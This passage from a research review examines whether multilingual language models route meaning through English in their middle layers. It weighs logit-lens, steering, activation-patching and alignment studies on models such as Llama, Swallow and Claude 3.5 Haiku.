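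The second test concerns the dominant language. The researchers gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia and compared the lens's probabilities for the Chinese token that comes next in the passage and for its English translation. Both were at chance in the early layers. After layer 17 the English token was more probable, and it remained so until layer 31. The test covers only places where the next token is a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation, which favours common words.

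To see whether the lead extends beyond the right word, Wu and colleagues estimated how strongly each token $w$ suggests a language $z$ from its frequency in web text in that language. They then weighted these estimates by the lens's probabilities:

$$p(z \mid h) \propto \sum_w p(z \mid w)\, p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, the middle layers of both Llama models leaned towards English when the text was Chinese, and the 70-billion-parameter versions gave similar results. Baichuan-2's middle layers leaned towards Chinese when the text was English. In BLOOM's middle layers, no language led, and the top tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM had still passed the first test, so a model can share a space between languages without that space looking like English, or any other language, through the logit lens. This is good evidence that sharing does not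 require a dominant language and that the lean towards English comes from the mix of training text.

The pattern also appears in arithmetic and code. When Llama-3 predicts a digit in a sum, its middle-layer representations are close to the English word for that number. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favour "and".

In the steering experiment, Wu and colleagues used the words "Good" and "Bad" to steer continuations of 1,000 text openings each in Spanish and Chinese. They added the vector at layer 17 and measured each continuation's sentiment, fluency and relevance to the opening. They made the vector from the difference between hidden states inside the network, rather than from rows of the output matrix. The rows for "Good" and "Bad" may differ in nearly the same way as the rows for the Spanish "Bueno" and "Malo", so a vector made from them could steer the Spanish text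 even without any shared processing in the middle of the network.

Steering with English words worked about as well overall as steering with words from the text's own language, but English did better in some cases. On Spanish text in Llama-2, English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while Spanish words barely changed it, to 0.143. In one of the Chinese tests, Chinese words raised Llama-2's average perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is, to 546, compared with 14 for English words. The results varied so much between repetitions that one or two collapsed runs probably account for nearly all of the 546.

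### Which words appear in English first

The tests so far mainly use nouns and short answers, but most sentences also contain articles, prepositions and conjunctions. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) let four larger models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and traced each output word through the earlier layers. In one example, where Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as the English "water", "lake" and "sun", while "du" and "le" had no English stage.

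To count how often models pass through English, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences and used the logit lens to decode tokens from the intermediate layers as it produced each word. GPT-4o judged whether these tokens included an English equivalent of the word or a close synonym, and the researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. These words may behave differently because they often have no single English counterpart. The French "du", for example, combines "of" and "the", and the article before "soleil" depends on the noun's gender.

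Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison between the models because languages such as Dutch share some spellings with English, like "water", and those words cannot show which language the model passed through. The share of Mandarin words with an English stage was 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. The share fell as the number of main training languages rose, from one for Gemma to five for Mixtral, eight for Llama and 23 for Aya.

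Schut and colleagues point out that this does not explain everything. French and German are main languages of both Mixtral and Llama, but Mixtral passed through English for 63 per cent of French words and 71 per cent of German ones, and Llama did so for 57 and 58 per cent. They suggest that smaller models have less room for separate representations and so rely more on English. Aya does not fit this explanation well, because it has half as many parameters as Llama but passed through English least.

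These percentages are also easy to misread. Wu and colleagues checked whether the English token was ahead of the Chinese one, but here a word counts as having an English stage if an English equivalent appears anywhere in the decoded layers. With dozens of layers and synonyms allowed, some matches will be accidental. In a Dutch sentence about growing vegetables, for example, the English "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken". Schut and colleagues see this as a possible sign of planning in English, but the English word may simply reflect "telen", another Dutch verb for growing crops, which was already in the prompt.

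Their steering experiment went further than that of Wu and colleagues. They gave a model an open-ended Dutch prompt and tried to make it write a sentence containing a chosen word, such as the Dutch word for "animal". To do this, they made a topic vector from sentences about the topic and added a second vector that pushed the output towards Dutch. They counted an attempt as successful if the word appeared and the text did not degenerate into stuttering. Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the output language.

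Schut and colleagues found that English steering vectors worked better than those from other languages. They conclude that the model's middle layers are centred on English, because vectors from all languages should work equally well in a universal space. Wu and colleagues had found that vectors from other languages worked about as well as English ones. The two experiments used different models, steered different things (a specific word or general sentiment) and built their vectors differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

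Tokenization could also explain an advantage for English vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English words in the test average 1.39 tokens and the German ones 2.12. A concept spread over several tokens may be harder to capture in a single vector, and the English vector would then work better because it captures the concept more accurately. In any case, the vectors for a topic were very similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

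In another test, Schut and colleagues blended the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. The models still named the right city about as reliably as before, with accuracy generally between the levels for the two languages. When one of the languages was English, the models were most likely to answer in English. This is consistent with facts being stored in a form shared across languages but biased towards English. However, a model whose middle layers favoured no language would produce the same result if it were biased towards English at output.

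### Models whose main language is not English

If the lean toward English comes from the training text, a different mix of languages should change it. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 is the English-centred model. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

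They used the three tasks from the Llama-2 experiments with 166 phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Since most of these phrases take several tokens, they fed the tokens in one at a time and multiplied the lens's probabilities at the same layer. The languages that led in the middle layers were broadly these:

| Model | Japanese answer | Chinese answer | French answer |
|---|---|---|---|
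| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | English, with some Japanese | English, with some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Japanese | Japanese | English |

The comparison between Llama-2 and Swallow is especially useful because Swallow was built by training Llama-2 further on Japanese. That training was enough to bring Japanese into the middle layers. But Swallow also has about 11,000 more tokens in its vocabulary, and given what Wendler and colleagues saw in Chinese, part of the change could come from new tokens for Japanese words.

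LLM-jp's switch between Chinese and French answers suggests that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the target language. Zhong and colleagues draw that conclusion, with one exception: when Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones. Shared spelling may contribute to the switch. In their example, "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, which begin with the same character, and the French "principe" begins like the English word. A state that raises the score of the first part of the Chinese answer therefore also raises the score of the Japanese one.

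They also found that the switch from English to Japanese is fairly uniform across words. For 30 words in Swallow, they averaged the change in hidden state from layer 26, where English usually led, to layer 40. Adding this average to the state at layer 26 turned the top tokens from English into Japanese. The change was concentrated in a small number of dimensions. For easy words, the last third of the network therefore seems to make much the same change whatever the word means.

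### Newer and more multilingual models

Later work broadly supports a link between the mix of languages in a model's training data and the language it uses internally. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation task on Llama-2, Aya-23 and the newer Apertus-8B, with English as neither source nor target. Llama-2 often gave English words a fairly high probability throughout its layers, while the more multilingual Apertus moved to the target language earlier. Their comparison of lenses gives reason to be cautious about the exact amount of English, but their ranking of the models agrees with Schut and colleagues' ranking.

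The pattern is less consistent in models that write out their reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning trace, using science questions in English. Qwen-3 moved towards English earlier than CAT-Thinking and a Swallow model. Those two had similar readings through most of the network, but in the last few layers Swallow moved to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. Models with similar readings in the middle layers can therefore write their reasoning in different languages. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so the study could only separate English from all other languages combined.

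The best language for written reasoning also varies with the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B did at least as well reasoning in Chinese as in English. A Japanese model, LLM-jp-3.1-13B, did best in Japanese. The paper's explanation is that models reason best in a language that is common in their training text. These scores are for written answers, so they are not direct evidence about the models' hidden states.

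Studies still usually find English in the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) surveys earlier work and describes the language-neutral regions in these layers as "mostly aligned towards English", though much of that earlier work examined English-dominated models.

### Does the route explain the errors?

Schut and colleagues write that English-centred processing causes models to perform worse in other languages, but the studies they cite for this show only that models do perform worse. Both the English-centred processing and the worse performance could result from the training data, without either causing the other. A model trained on little Estonian will have learned few Estonian words, and its middle layers will also favour the language most common in its training data.

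The clearest sign of distortion comes from Zhong and colleagues, who asked models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins. The answer is April, but in Llama-2's middle layers the leading answer was "nine", for September, when American schools start. In Swallow the wrong month appeared at a single layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. The Llama-2 result is what the pivot account predicts, because the model's English-leaning middle layers supplied an answer that is right for another country. Its later layers then replaced that answer with April, so the final answer was correct. A single question isn't enough to tell how often later layers fail to make this correction, and only those failures would produce wrong answers.

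In the Llama-2 experiments, the middle layers favoured the correct English word for translations into Estonian, as they did for Chinese, and shifted to the target language only at the end. But Llama-2 produced the right Estonian word much less often than the right Chinese one. The English stage looked the same on average in both cases, so passing through English cannot by itself explain the difference in accuracy.

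## Is the shared middle English, or neutral with a lean towards English?

The English words that appear in the middle layers can be read in two ways. The middle of the network may be English, in which case a model converts the concepts in a French or Telugu question into those that English words express. Or the middle may be neutral, holding concepts that belong to no language and look English only because they lie nearer to English words than to others. Wendler and colleagues' "concept space" is a version of the neutral reading. BLOOM also fits this reading, since its middle layers share meanings across languages with no language dominant.

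Whether the shared middle is English or neutral matters most for concepts that have no English word of their own. French has one verb for knowing a fact, "savoir", and another for knowing a person or a place, "connaître". In an English middle, both would become "know", and the later layers would have to infer the right verb from the rest of the sentence. "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, would be harder to preserve because no English word is close in meaning. In a neutral middle, such concepts can have their own directions if the model has seen enough text to learn them. A lean towards English would then affect which words the logit lens prints, but the model would not necessarily lose any meaning.

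### Moving a concept without its language

Dumas and colleagues tested whether models store a concept separately from the language of the word that expresses it. In the experiment with the German "book" and the French "lemon", they patched the last position of the prompt. The output language began to change at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B (counting from 0), but the concept began to change only at about layer 16. This separation was weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, where the two computations seem to overlap more.

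Two hypotheses fit this pattern. Under the first, the hidden state at a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

$$z = z_C + z_\ell$$

Under the second hypothesis, concept and language are entangled. The model has separate German and French concepts of a book, and it needs a different translation mechanism for every pair of languages.

To change the concept without changing the language, the researchers moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the word itself. They replaced the states at the French word for "lemon" with those at the German word for "book", from a chosen layer through the final one. For every starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". Patches that started later didn't work because information about the original word had already reached the last position in the prompt.

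Both hypotheses allow that result, so Dumas and colleagues needed a test on which they disagree. They ran five prompts about the same concept, with the word given in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the five states before patching them in:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are separate, the average keeps the concept and blurs only the language, but if they are entangled, it mixes five different things and translation should suffer. The probability of the right Chinese word went up. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different solved examples brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the variety of languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, because the model may interpret a word poorly in one language and the other four correct it. They found the same improvement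 in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

The averaged states work for defining concepts as well as naming them. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues gave the model a short dictionary in which it had to define the last word. When they replaced that word's states with the average for a different concept, the model defined the new concept instead. They scored the definitions by their similarity to reference definitions. Definitions from patched states scored as well as or better than those the model wrote when given the word itself, and averages over several languages did slightly better than single languages.

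These results rule out a middle in which every language keeps its own concepts, but they are only partial evidence against a purely English middle. In Llama-2-7B the concept reaches the last position at about layers 16 to 20, and the averaging experiment indicates that the five languages already share it by then. The model therefore doesn't carry a Russian or Spanish concept to the last position and translate it into English there, which is one way to picture a literal pivot. But the experiment doesn't show whether $z_C$ is neutral or English. If the model turned each of the five words into the English "book" at the word's own position, the average would also be the English "book", and it would translate just as well.

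### Training with less English, or none

Another approach is to change the training data and see whether the shared middle survives. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and their training text was 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent English, with the rest split equally among the other languages. A fifth model was trained only on the other four languages. All used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between the models should come from the training text.

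The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and measured how multilingual each feature is. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of language $l$ among the text sequences that activate feature $f$, the score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores log 5, or about 1.6. Harrasse and colleagues weighted each score by how often the feature is active and averaged over each layer. In all the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The existing model Llama-3.2-1B showed much the same pattern. Models with only 4 layers, trained on children's stories, did not, so the pattern seems to require more than a few layers.

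The model trained without English had the same curve, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This is better evidence than BLOOM that a shared middle doesn't need English, because the researchers controlled the mix of training text. It doesn't show what happens in a model trained mostly on English, where a feature could respond to all five languages and still represent an English word.

Harrasse and colleagues looked for that kind of bias directly. They took the features that contributed to a correct answer and compared each feature's direction $d$ with the row $W_t$ of the output matrix for each token $t$:

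$$\text{sim}(t) = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} \cdot W_t$$

They ranked the whole vocabulary by this similarity and compared the positions of the right answer in the prompt's language and its English equivalent. On average the two ranked about equally at every mixture, including 90 per cent English. This supports the neutral reading, but the choice of features biases the test towards the prompt's language. Features that helped to produce a French answer, for example, will tend to favour the French word, which could hide a mild lean towards English.

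The paper also contains a result that supports the opposite reading. It reports that the overlap between features specific to English and those specific to another language rises from about 77 per cent in the 20 per cent model to 84 per cent in the 90 per cent model, and it interprets this as convergence on an English-dominated space. These figures don't fit the paper's definition. A feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so it could be specific to both English and French only if exactly half were in each. Overlaps near 80 per cent must measure something else, so they are weak evidence for either reading.

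### Words that barely reach the shared features

If models share their middle layers between languages, it is not obvious why they still do worse outside English. Harrasse and colleagues traced attribution graphs for two simple tasks. In one, the model had to give the opposite of "men", and in the other, it had to continue a list such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all". They manually clustered features that seemed to do the same job, with the help of automatically generated descriptions.

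When the model was asked for the opposite of "men", two clusters competed. One linked men with women and favoured "women", while the other copied "men" from the prompt. In the model with 90 per cent English, the first cluster was missing from the Arabic graph, and the model got the answer wrong. The cluster appeared in the Arabic graph once the English share fell to 50 per cent. It may have been present but weak in the 90 per cent model, because the researchers prune each graph to the features that account for most of the effect on the output, which could have removed a weak cluster.

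They repaired the errors by steering. For a cluster with features $f_1$ to $f_n$, they added

$$v = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

to the residual stream, where $v(f_i)$ is the direction that feature $f_i$ writes. They tried strengths $\alpha$ from 1 to 30 for the men-and-women cluster and from −30 to −1 for the copying cluster. Some setting produced the right answer in every case that had failed. This shows that the later layers can write "women" in Arabic when they get a strong enough signal. It is weaker evidence that the missing cluster caused the error, since a large push towards "women" and away from "men" could yield the right answer whatever had gone wrong.

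The sports task is more informative, because the researchers ran it on the model trained on equal shares of all five languages. The model failed only in Arabic. Strengthening the cluster for naming sports corrected the answer, so the model had the features but did not activate them enough. In both tasks, English activated the relevant clusters most strongly, though the gap was smaller in the balanced model.

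Harrasse and colleagues put part of the remaining gap down to the way the tokenizer splits words. Equal training data had not made it equally good at every language. The comparison with English uses morphemes, the smallest units of a word that carry meaning:

| Measure | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between token and morpheme boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
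| Tokens with no meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer cuts "reading" into two meaningful pieces, "read" and "ing", but it cuts the Arabic "tafaqad" ("inspect") into "taf" and "qad", which mean nothing separately. The first layers, up to layer 3, then reassemble the words, and these layers are a large part of a 12-layer network. The more a language's words are split, the weaker the link from its tokens to the clusters that produce the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. Five languages are too few to isolate the cause, because Arabic also differs from English in script and grammar. Further training on Arabic or German made the early layers better at assembling words, while further training on Chinese made them worse.

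These failures don't require an English middle. The opposite of "men" is the same concept in Arabic and English, so going through English would not have distorted it. The Arabic words activated the shared features too weakly, which could happen whether those features were English or neutral. In the pivot account, these are cases where a language maps poorly onto the shared space.

### English as the default output

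English could still be favoured when the model moves from the shared space to its output. In the late layers of their models, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features that are active on at least half of all tokens in one language. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, the translated answer rose sharply in the ranking, though it usually reached the top only after further changes. The dominant language had fewer such features than the others. A model trained mostly on English may therefore write in English unless something pushes it towards another language.

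Anthropic found more detailed evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the few closed models in the debate. Its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced the answers with a cross-layer transcoder. The same core features for smallness and for opposites activated in all three languages. Together they triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the resulting graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

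The researchers swapped the three parts of the task one at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Both sets of replacement features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. In every language, the swap to synonyms needed about four times the features' normal strength to change the answer. Replacing the early features that mark the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

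To test whether features are shared beyond such exercises, they compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. The overlap was much greater in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, and greater than for unrelated paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Models may therefore become less tied to particular languages as they grow, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

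English differs from the other languages at the last step, where the shared features for largeness connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. To answer in French or Chinese, the model relies more on extra features that represent saying a word in that language. The English quotation-mark features do little to promote "large" directly and mostly suppress other features that would have pushed the model away from English. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output.

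This may explain what the logit lens shows. If a neutral concept connects directly to its English word but needs later layers to reach the French one, a lens that skips those layers will always show the English word. The English in the middle layers would then reflect how the model turns concepts into words, and the concept itself would be no more English than French. However, this explanation applies a finding from one model to another, and the feature directions in Harrasse and colleagues' small models showed no bias towards English words. The two findings may differ because of the models' size, their training text or the features the researchers chose.

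The swaps in Claude also don't settle whether the shared middle is English or neutral. All the replacement features came from English, and they would work in French and Chinese even if the middle were English. A better test would be to take features from a Chinese prompt and use them in English. If they worked as well as English features do in Chinese, neither language would have the advantage. The steering experiments of Schut and colleagues suggest they might not, since vectors from English generally worked best.

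### Concepts that English lacks

The concepts in these experiments are easy to express in English. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 words for drawable things in Basic English, a simplified form of the language, so every concept they tested has a short, common English name. The other studies used men and women, sports, seasons, weekdays, and small and large. An English middle would lose almost nothing on such concepts, so success on them can't show that the middle is neutral. Dumas and colleagues concede this and name "Waldeinsamkeit" as a case they didn't study.

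A second objection is that people and programs that label features in English may put "women" on a feature whose meaning in Arabic is slightly different. The entropy score avoids this problem because it depends only on which languages activate a feature. But it may overstate how much the languages share. A transcoder has a limited number of features, so training may use one feature for five languages instead of five slightly different ones, merging concepts that the model keeps apart. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training once their transcoders explained more than 70 per cent of the variance, and fine differences between languages could be in the part they left unexplained.

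Two of their examples come closer to culturally specific concepts. When given the prompt "The best dish is..." in several languages, Llama-3.2-1B named foods that suited each one, and the middle layers were again the most multilingual. A shared middle can therefore coexist with answers that vary by culture, but measuring which layers are multilingual doesn't show whether a dish kept its local meaning as it passed through them. The other example comes from the model with 20 per cent English, where some features connected the Arabic word "qalb" ("heart") with an older sense of change or transformation. English has no such link, so the connection can't have come from an English concept of the heart. But "heart" and the verb "to turn over" are spelled the same in ordinary Arabic script, so the features may be responding to the spelling.

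The averaging experiment cannot resolve the question for "Waldeinsamkeit", because other languages have no equivalents to average. It could be adapted for distinctions that other languages make but English does not. "Connaître" has close counterparts in the Spanish "conocer" and the German "kennen", and "savoir" in "saber" and "wissen". A researcher could average the states for each set and patch them into a prompt that translates into Italian, which has "conoscere" and "sapere". If the middle is English, both averages would stand for "know" and the model would mix up the two Italian verbs, whereas a model with a neutral middle should keep them apart. The dictionary prompt would suit a concept found in only one language. If the states of "Waldeinsamkeit" were patched into it, a model with a neutral middle should be able to write about solitude and trees. The word would need to be common enough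 for the model to have learned it, and preferably not a compound whose parts (here "forest" and "loneliness") reveal its meaning.

Even a shared middle that passed these tests could have an English bias in its content. Llama-2's middle layers put the start of the Japanese school year in September, which could come from a language-neutral concept learned mostly from text about American schools. Dumas and colleagues themselves suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared concept space.

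## Do languages fail when their processing departs from the English path?

If a model processes text in English-leaning middle layers, as the English-pivot account holds, it should answer more accurately when a text's hidden states resemble those of its English translation. A model should therefore do better in French than in Telugu because the hidden states of French sentences are closer to those of their English translations. The same should hold for individual questions within one language. Researchers call this resemblance "alignment", and they have both measured it and tried to change it.

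### Alignment and accuracy across languages

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, compared alignment with accuracy in more than a hundred languages. For each language they took 100 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences with human-checked translations. A sentence counts as aligned if it is more similar to its own translation than to any other English sentence, and if that translation is also more similar to it than to any other sentence in the language. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in the language and sentence $j$ in English, the score at one layer is the share of sentences that pass:

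$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii} > \max_{j \ne i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\Big)$$

With 100 sentences, each pair has to rank above 198 others, so a high score almost never occurs by chance. The researchers then averaged the score over a model's layers.

They compared these alignment scores with the accuracy of nine open models, eight with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The tests were multiple-choice, with reading-comprehension questions from Belebele in 116 languages and translated exam and science questions in just over 30. The correlation between alignment and accuracy averaged 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

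Raw cosine similarity correlated less strongly with Belebele accuracy than the alignment score did (0.77 versus 0.93 for the first Gemma model). The raw similarity between translations also correlated at 0.92 with the raw similarity between unrelated sentences, so much of it reflects how close a language's sentences lie to English ones in general, regardless of meaning.

Two comparisons between models fit the pivot account well. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are about equally good at Belebele in English, with 84 and 85 per cent, but Gemma is better aligned and averages 56 per cent in the other languages to Mistral's 45. Llama-2 is better aligned than another model, OLMo, but it is much worse in English (48 per cent to OLMo's 77), and it does no better than OLMo in other languages. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that alignment can only pass on abilities that a model has in English. Their ideal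 prediction for a test with four options is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\mu\, a_{\text{en}}$$

where $a_{\text{en}}$ is the accuracy in English and the quarter is what guessing would achieve.

### A common cause

As with the lean towards English, the training text could be a common cause. Suppose that alignment $A$ and accuracy $P$ both depend on the amount of data $D$ in a roughly linear way, and that neither affects the other. Then

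$$r_{AP} = r_{AD}\, r_{PD}$$

If alignment and accuracy each correlate at 0.95 with the amount of training text, and neither affects the other, they will correlate with each other at about 0.90, the figure that Kargaran and colleagues found. The translation-barrier account predicts the same pattern, since the ability to put an answer into words also grows with the amount of training text. Machine translation may add to the correlation, because the exam and science questions were machine-translated, and translation tends to be worst in the languages that models know least.

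The comparison of Mistral with Gemma also has this problem, because Gemma may have learned from more text in other languages, which would improve everything at once.

### Within one language

Questions in the same language share the same training data, so comparing them removes the most obvious common cause. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in 24 languages with Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya-23-8B. They used Belebele and two tests with two options per question: XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, and XCOPA, which asks for a plausible cause or effect. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered correctly in the other language.

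Their main measure, the Discriminative Alignment Index or DALI, looks at a question together with its possible answers. In their illustration, the premise is "I am a cat" and the options are "Meow" and "Woof". The French premise followed by "Miaou" should be closer to the English premise followed by "Meow" than to the one followed by "Woof", and the same should hold for the other option. In general, with premise $P$, options $o_i$ and cosine similarity $S$, a question is aligned if

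$$S\big((P+o_i)_{\text{en}}, (P+o_i)_{\text{fr}}\big) > S\big((P+o_i)_{\text{en}}, (P+o_j)_{\text{fr}}\big) \quad \text{for all } i \ne j$$

With only two options, a story can easily pass this test by luck. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, 92.9 per cent of the Hindi stories passed. A stricter version also requires each translated pair to be closer together than the two endings are in either language. Only 64.9 per cent passed this version. The third measure applies Kargaran and colleagues' test to the premises alone.

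For Llama-3.1-8B, the three measures gave 33 comparisons across languages and tests. In 30 of them, solved questions were aligned more often than failed ones. But only eight differences were statistically significant, and five of those were in Hindi. None were in Thai, although the model's error rate on Belebele was the same in both languages. All but two of the 33 differences were below 10 percentage points.

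Ravisankar and colleagues describe the association as strong. Its direction is consistent, and they found similar differences in the other two models, but these numbers make alignment a poor guide to which question a model will get wrong. Comparing questions within a single language also doesn't remove every common cause. A Hindi passage full of rare words would be harder to align with English and harder to reason about, even if alignment had no effect on reasoning.

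The format of the tests is better evidence in this dispute than the alignment measures are. The model answers with a letter, and the letters are the same in every language, so it has almost nothing to translate at the end. Yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.3 per cent on Belebele in English and 55.4 per cent in both Hindi and Thai. It failed in Hindi on 257 of the 723 questions it answered correctly in English. A translation barrier can explain few of those failures, so most must arise while the model reads the question or works on it, the two stages where the pivot account locates the problem.

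### Swapping in the English state

To test whether poor alignment causes these failures, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question in English, which the model answered correctly, and in another language, which it answered incorrectly. Then they copied the hidden state from the English run into the other run, at the last or second-to-last token of the prompt, and checked whether the correct answer letter now had the highest score.

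A patch might work only because the English state already encodes the correct answer letter, so the control donor was an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. The clearest result came from 148 Belebele questions that the model had failed in Italian. Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9 per cent of them. For 41.2 per cent of the questions, only the English version of the same question worked, so a good part of the effect came from the question's content. The other languages showed a similar pattern.

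This is good evidence that the later layers could have produced the right answer if the Italian run had given them the right state. It's weaker evidence that the Italian state failed because it was unlike English. By layer 14, the English run may have computed at least part of the answer, in which case the patch would transfer that along with the meaning of the question. Using a donor from a third language would help separate these explanations. If a Spanish run that solved the same question repaired the Italian one equally often, the repair would depend on the donor having solved the question rather than on its language. Ravisankar and colleagues compared other languages only with English. The averaging experiment of Dumas and colleagues, which worked without English donors, suggests that a Spanish donor might do well.

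### Answers that come before the written reasoning

Multiple-choice questions need little reasoning. Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning models allows a similar comparison on mathematics, where the answers are numerals. They cut off the written trace at successive points. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy is the mean over all cut-off points, and the latent reasoning score again excludes answers already written in the trace.

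| Language | Grade school: average accuracy | Grade school: latent reasoning score | Competition: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

On the grade-school problems, most of the early gains came before the right number appeared in the visible trace. Larger models did better at this in every language, while the 7-billion-parameter version had a latent reasoning score of only 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of these answers. Liu and colleagues reworded the problems that the largest model had solved without a trace, and within ten attempts, still without a trace, it solved 81 per cent of them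 in English and 83 per cent in Swahili.

To see whether the languages take different routes, the researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct number through the layers. Within a given model, the curves had nearly the same shape in all 11 languages, including those with low accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that all the languages share one computation. But the curves would also look like this if every number, right or wrong, became more probable in the layers where the model prepares to write a number. Tracking a wrong number as well would have distinguished these two explanations. Under either one, the curves don't show a layer where Swahili leaves the English path and its answers then go wrong.

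The hidden states themselves are a more direct test. Across the cut-off points, those of high-resource languages were closest to the English ones. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish an English-centred process, because two runs that reach the same correct answer may look alike for that reason alone. They therefore separated the problems that the model solved from those it didn't:

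- In German, wrong runs stayed nearly as close to English as right ones, especially early in the trace.
- In Thai, right runs were closer to English than wrong ones.
- In Swahili, both were far from English, and relatively closer to other languages.

The German result shows that similarity to English doesn't depend on shared correct answers, and that a run can stay close to the English one and still fail. Thai behaves as the pivot account predicts, but the caveat also fits Thai best, since only the correct Thai runs share their answer with a correct English run. In Swahili, distance from English goes with low overall accuracy but does little to predict which problems fail.

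These similarities are raw cosines, with no unrelated problems for comparison. Kargaran and colleagues' results show how much of a raw cosine can be unrelated to meaning. Corresponding tenths of a Thai trace and an English one also may not reach the same step of the solution.

Outside the two weakest languages, accuracy doesn't follow closeness to English very well. French belongs to the group closest to English, but the model did better in Thai. On the competition problems, there is too little hidden reasoning to compare, even in English. Average accuracy on those problems was only a third as high in German as in English, even though German aligns closely with English.

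Later training also changes the gap. Liu and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base: an ordinary instruction-tuned one, the DeepSeek-R1 version, and Nemotron, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. On the grade-school problems, average accuracy in English rose across the three from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.88, while in Telugu it fell from 0.49 to 0.39 to 0.26. Because the models share a base, the amount of Telugu in its training text can't explain that difference.

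However, the problem could be in the writing, because the models had to reason in the language of the question. A model whose later training was mostly in English may have become worse at writing out its steps in Telugu.

### Training that pulls languages together

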